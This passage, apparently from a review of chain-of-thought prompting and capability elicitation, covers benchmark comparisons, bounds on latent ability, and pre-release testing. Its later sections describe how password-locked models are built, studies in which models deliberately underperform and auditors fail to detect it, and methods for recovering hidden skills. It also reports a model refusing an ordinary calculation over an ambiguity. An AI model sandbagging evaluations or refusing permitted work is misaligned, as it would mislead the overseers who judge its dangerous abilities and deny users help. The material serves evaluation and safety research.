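Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some trick questions, where the model's first answer was right and further reasoning led it to a wrong one. In tests of whether models can work out what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned for longer. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the failures,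 which suggests that the length itself did some of the harm, and that the pattern doesn't arise only because models write more about harder questions.

### Prompts for models that already reason

In 2025 Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested chain-of-thought prompting on reasoning and non-reasoning models, with 25 trials per question. They compared it with requesting an answer and with giving the question alone and letting the model reply freely. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary of the report, the prompt helped non-reasoning models, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. A reasoning model already writes out its steps in both comparison conditions, so the result shows that asking for them is redundant, though the steps themselves may still be useful.

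Two studies on GSM8K compare prompts against a baseline in which the model replies freely. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models with the question alone, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a set of rules called "Sculpting". The rules tell the model that it is "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbid it to use common sense or outside knowledge.

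| Model | Problems | Question alone | Step-by-step request | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the change between GPT-4o and GPT-5 a "Prompting Inversion" and argues that rules that guide a weaker model hinder a stronger one. In one case, GPT-5 refused to calculate a lemonade stand's takings because "the same price" might have meant the same total. This is evidence against the extra rules but not against written steps, since GPT-5 still solved 31 more of the 1,317 problems when simply asked to write out its steps than when given the question alone.

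The evidence for the inversion is weak. Khan ran each prompt once, and Sculpting's lead on GPT-4o amounts to four problems. Some of the examples are also doubtful. One that supposedly shows a reasoning error ends in the right answer. Another counts 17 as the wrong next term for 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, although the gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 make it the natural answer. And because some GSM8K questions are faulty, scores of 94% and 96% may partly reflect how a model handles bad questions.

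In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether worked examples still help, averaging each result over ten runs. The prompts in the table's second column use eight random examples from GSM8K's training data, and those in the last column use eight solutions that the model itself had written after the trigger phrase.

| Model | Eight worked examples | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Eight of the model's own solutions |
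|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 73.0% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.4% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 82.0% |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored almost 11 points lower with human-written examples than with no examples. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. The model did much better when the examples were its own solutions, which supports this explanation. Llama, the least specialised of the three, still needed some prompting. Given only a question about mixing fruit drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct answer, 15, and finally went back to 16.

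The effect on Qwen is smaller than the paper's text suggests. Qwen's best score with human-written examples is 83.4% in the text, but the paper's results include one of 87.6%, only a point below its score with the question alone. Qwen's score also depended on how its answers were extracted. With one example, it scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's format and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its answer. The study appeared in August 2026, but it covers only GSM8K and tests three small models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about today's strongest models.

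Built-in reasoning can also take much longer than a direct answer. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted individual people's survey answers, turning reasoning on made Ministral 3 about 3 times slower, Gemma 4 about 5 times and Qwen 3 about 21 times. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, though the predictions correlated somewhat better with the real answers. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that reasoning could make a model more than ten times slower for a moderate average improvement. The extra time is easier to justify on mathematics, given gains of 25 points or more.

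### Whether only large models benefit

The 2022 claim that only very large models benefit from chain-of-thought prompting is outdated, but whether larger models benefit more also depends on whether the direct answers used for comparison are requested or forced. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in seven series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, they gained more in six series with requested answers and all eight with forced ones, and on GSM8K in four and three. On each benchmark, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the smallest model's accuracy in at most three series.

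In 2022, Wei and colleagues used direct prompts whose examples contained only answers, which nearly stops models from reasoning unasked. Their direct scores were therefore probably close to what the models would have scored if forced to answer without reasoning, so faulty measurement probably didn't mislead the researchers. The models have changed more than the measurement has, because developers now train even small models on written reasoning.

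The more recent claim that older and smaller models benefit most is less well supported, because it rests on comparisons with requested answers and free replies. Across the 29 models, each additional point of direct accuracy on MATH-500 went with about 1.07 more points of gain over forced answers, but only 0.03 over requested ones. On GSM8K, stronger models gained more over forced answers but less over requested ones. Stronger models reasoned without being asked, which made their gains look smaller.

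This trend can't continue indefinitely, because a model that is nearly always right has little left to gain. With forced answers, Qwen4-Max was right 83.9% of the time on its 100 MATH-500 questions, so it could gain at most 16.1 points. Written reasoning added 15.0 points, about a third of the median gain for the 29 smaller models, but this removed more than nine-tenths of Qwen4-Max's errors.

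## What a prompt can and cannot show about latent ability

Measured scores depend on the prompt, but people usually want to know what the model itself can do. Scores can only partly show this because, as Gwern put it in 2020, sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

### The best score so far is a lower bound

The rule has a simple mathematical form. Choose a set of elicitation methods to allow, such as all prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, and let s(e) be the accuracy the model would reach with method e on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The model's latent ability is the highest s(e) in the set. Researchers can try only some of the methods, and the best of those can't beat the best of them all:

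max s(e) over the methods tried ≤ max s(e) over the methods allowed.

The best score so far is therefore a lower bound, and further failures can't reduce it.

The inequality applies to true accuracies, which a test measures with error. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and someone tries each on 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average, which is not a valid lower bound. Researchers can avoid this mistake by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another.

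A single success can mislead too. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) notes that a model may have memorised an example, or a strategy for it, without being able to do the task in general. The risk is greatest when someone has picked the example for a demonstration, as may have happened with a well-known unicorn that an early version of GPT-4 drew by writing graphics code. Bowman still considers positive results on well-designed tests much more reliable than negative ones. With a suitable prompt, a model often does well on many instances of a task.

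### When failure becomes evidence

Repeated attempts with one prompt mostly show how well the model does with that prompt, and a different prompt might still work. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts with the same prompt, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% chance would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 95% of the time.

To judge whether a model has an ability, an evaluator needs several different methods and a rough estimate of how often each would reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose the evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the ability, and each method has a 70% chance of revealing it if it exists. If the model has the ability, three independent methods all fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If it lacks the ability, all three are certain to fail. After three failures, the probability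 that the model has the ability is 0.027 / (0.027 + 1), or about 2.6%.

This result depends on the 70% figure and on the methods being independent. Three prompts that all demand an immediate answer may fail for the same reason, so together they may provide little more evidence than one. Evaluators can check the 70% figure by trying the same methods on a model known to have the ability. Even a convincing failure applies only to the model tested, and Bowman warns against concluding from it that no language model can do the task.

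A proof can sometimes establish that a model lacks an ability. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a system that must say whether two random bits differ but can see only the first. No prompt can raise its accuracy above 50%, because the answer depends on the bit it can't see. A tool that reveals the second bit would remove the limit, so the proof applies only to the system with its current inputs and tools. Similarly, the theorems about transformers that answer without written steps rule out some computations however the prompt is worded.

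Testing alone rarely gives such a firm upper limit. Liu proves that if tasks vary so much that the exact same situation is unlikely to recur, a finite number of tests doesn't reduce the worst-case uncertainty about a system at all. This worst case is pessimistic because it allows a system's behaviour in one situation to be unrelated to its behaviour in every other. Actual models behave similarly in similar situations, so failures on a varied set of tasks are some evidence of a limit.

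### Prompts that contain the solution

When a model fails a task, someone can always claim that another prompt would have worked. If any text counts as a prompt, no experiment can refute this claim, and it is trivially true for most questions because the prompt can include the answer. The claim becomes testable when it specifies which prompts are allowed and how much effort can go into finding one. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that trying 1,000 prompts on practice questions will find one that lets the model answer half of a new set correctly.

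Testing on new questions also limits what the prompt can contribute, because a prompt can't include answers to questions its author has never seen. The five words "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy by 30 points on more than a thousand GSM8K problems, so the solutions must have come from the model. A scratchpad demonstration contributes more because it spells out a procedure. Success then shows that the model can follow the procedure, but not that it could devise one. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' model solved almost all of the word problems that people had split up by hand, but splitting them up was the part that was difficult for the model.

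A person who chooses among a model's replies also contributes information. Picking the correct one of 16 different replies can supply up to 4 bits, as much as answering four yes-or-no questions. This applies to transcripts such as Robertson's, in which a person regenerated some of GPT-3's replies. A majority vote among replies is better evidence of what a model can do, because a program can count the votes without knowing the correct answer.

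### Brief answers from large models

An instruction to be brief doesn't help with any particular problem, so if a model does better when given one, that is good evidence it could already solve the problem. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which large models did worse than small ones. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models under three conditions: the ordinary prompt, a request for a brief answer (under 50 words for mathematics), and a request for the answer alone.

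| Prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Large models still trailed small ones overall, but they moved ahead on two of the benchmarks. On GSM8K, they went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 points ahead, and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 points ahead. These results come from only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the small models' lead grew slightly.

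Hakim concludes that large models have superior latent abilities that standard prompts hide, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Hakim picked the problems because large models had done badly on them with the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt was likely to help those models. Hakim also acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tended to write too much. Some of the gain may come from the scoring, since replies were limited to 512 tokens and counted as wrong if the scoring program couldn't find an answer in them. The program was right on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen replies, but it may have done worse on these unusual problems.

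Still, a 26-point rise is hard to explain by scoring alone, and it shows that the large models could solve more of these problems than their first scores suggested. It is much weaker evidence about how large and small models compare in general. With ordinary prompts, large models did better than small ones on 48.1% of all problems and worse on 7.7%.

### GPT-3 after its release

Written reasoning is the best-known ability to emerge after a model's release. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and the chain-of-thought paper appeared about 20 months later, in January 2022. In his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak calls this a case study in AI risk, because a publicly released model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. It may therefore be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

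Bowman makes a similar argument. Developers have to decide whether to release a model while knowing only some of what it can do. No known test can rule out that users will later find a way to bring out an important ability the developers missed, as users did with GPT-3.

The discovery took less than the full 19 months. Players of AI Dungeon were getting GPT-3 to work through arithmetic by July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. It took the rest of that time for someone to publish broad, controlled evidence. This doesn't weaken the argument about testing before release, because the discovery came from users rather than from OpenAI's published tests.

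It is less certain how much people had underestimated the original GPT-3, because Kojima and colleagues tested a later version whose instruction tuning may have improved its reasoning. EleutherAI's arithmetic test is better evidence, since it used an unmodified GPT-3.

This surprise is unlikely to recur, since developers now train models to write out their reasoning. But there is a more recent case of the same kind. Well over a year after Claude 3 Opus was released, Greenblatt discovered that filler tokens help it. The gain was far smaller, but it also came from a prompt anyone could have tried.

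### What a prompt is worth in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues expressed the benefit of prompts and other cheap methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a special prompt, and reaching that score without the prompt would take training computation C′, the gain is C′ / C.

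For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, while PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% with answers-only demonstrations. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger model took about nine times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated the gain at about 9. The table gives some of their other estimates.

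| Method | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Joining the last letters of words | More than 67 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Seven tests of knowledge, language and logic, with different models | 1.2 to 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | More than 26 |
| Few-shot prompting | Questions about everyday physics and about conversations | About 2 |

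The low figures for chain-of-thought prompting are partly due to the tasks, which involve little mathematics. The high figures are partly due to PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. The extra computation therefore improved the model less than it should have, which made the prompt look more valuable by comparison. The measure fails when larger models do no better than smaller ones. On AQuA, a model with 175 billion parameters did worse than one with 52 billion, so the formula gave a meaningless gain of 0.05, even though chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

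These estimates describe models from 2020 to 2023, and asking for written steps probably helps much less now. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a chain of thought also makes each answer up to ten times as expensive to generate.

### Skills hidden behind a password

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, but it can also teach new ones. Researchers can distinguish the two by starting with a model that certainly has a skill and training it to hide it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to make such a model:

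1. A weak model and a strong model both answer a set of problems.
2. Each problem goes into the training data twice, once with the weak answer and once with the strong answer. The version with the strong answer has a password before and after the problem.
3. Fine-tuning on this data produces a model that answers well when it sees the password and poorly otherwise.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." The model therefore had to learn the particular password instead of responding to any odd sentence. The choice of password made very little difference.

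Someone who doesn't know the password sees a weak model, while the researchers know how well it can really do. They can then measure how much of the hidden skill a method recovers:

recovery = (accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy).

If a model scores 30% when locked, 70% with the password and 68% after elicitation, the recovery is 95%.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct answers, is the most widely used method for recovering a hidden skill, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). A few correct demonstrations are enough, which suggests that the model already had the skill, since so few answers could hardly teach a whole subject.

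Other methods change the model's hidden states while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set one component of the hidden states to a reference value from honest behaviour. On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

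Le and colleagues also explain why an earlier study by Hofstätter and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), failed to unlock models by adding a fixed amount to their hidden states. A locked model's accuracy stays low until the component comes close to its honest value, and then rises. A change that is too small therefore appears to do nothing, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the model lacks the skill.

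The component also depends on how the model came to hide its skill. Le and colleagues found different components for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an evaluator who doesn't know the cause may look for the wrong one. The subject mattered much less. A component identified with grade-school science questions also released hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding, so evaluators may not need dangerous questions to find it.

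### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers use password-locked models as stand-ins for models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. In another common design, they prompt an ordinary model with a reason to underperform and an instruction to do so. Bowman warned in 2023 that more capable models can better recognise the circumstances of their training, so they may learn to behave as expected in training and differently elsewhere.

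Repeated failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model may be underperforming deliberately, because a single cause could then explain all of them. A clearer prompt may fix a failure caused by unclear wording, but a model that is failing on purpose can fail on the clearer prompt too. Suppose that in the earlier example there is a 20% chance that the model, if it has the ability, would hide it from every prompt. After three failures, the probability that it has the ability would be 18%, instead of 2.6%. Further failures, however many, couldn't bring it below about 17%.

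*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team examined the models' answers, internal states and response to training, but could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the normal ones.

Elicitation worked better than detection. Prompts were unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought the underperforming models to full performance. This training sometimes also improved the normal models, so a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The reason for the rise matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do. But the method requires at least one correct answer, which may be hard to get for a task that nobody has solved.

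### Information that a model doesn't state

Researchers can also look for unstated knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's hidden states. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict what a user's request requires. For example, working out an 18% tip and adding the total to an expense report requires a calculation and a change to a file, but no outside information. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on 920 requests.

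| What the request requires | Probe | Model's stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Calculation or other processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| A change to something outside the conversation | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three labels correct | 94.0% | 68.0% |

Much of the 26-point gap probably comes from a difference in training. The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model got a description of the labels and four examples. Simple classifiers trained on the same requests, but without access to Llama's hidden states, also did much better than the model's stated answers, getting all three labels right 83% to 86% of the time. Some of the labels follow conventions that a model would have to learn. For instance, a request to find a hotel never counts as a change, even if the user means to book a room.

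The hidden states seem to contain information beyond the wording of the request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, while the text-only classifiers did so 36% to 39% of the time.

This shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden information affects which tools a model chooses, and they acknowledge that a different prompt might have improved the model's stated answers. Reference-grafting is stronger evidence of ability because changing the hidden states led the models to give correct answers.

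### Testing before a release

The difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do matters most when a developer is checking for dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators use the best available elicitation methods and still treat the result as a lower bound, since later methods may draw out more. They also suggested keeping a safety buffer by taking protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

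Anthropic's 2023 safety policy had such a buffer. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and reached a danger threshold if it passed half of the tasks. It could therefore reach the threshold while failing most of its attempts.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that, until detection improves, developers remove possible sandbagging by training a model on the same kind of task as the test. This is a stricter standard than trying several prompts, and outside evaluators can meet it only if the developer lets them train the model or trains it for them.

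Nobody knows how much further improvement is possible, so it is hard to decide how large a safety buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several methods brings diminishing returns, but had too little data to test this. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people could afford to improve a model after its release. Rules that cover only large training runs would miss these improvements. A smaller buffer may be enough if the developer monitors how people use the model and can restrict access, but the developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights.
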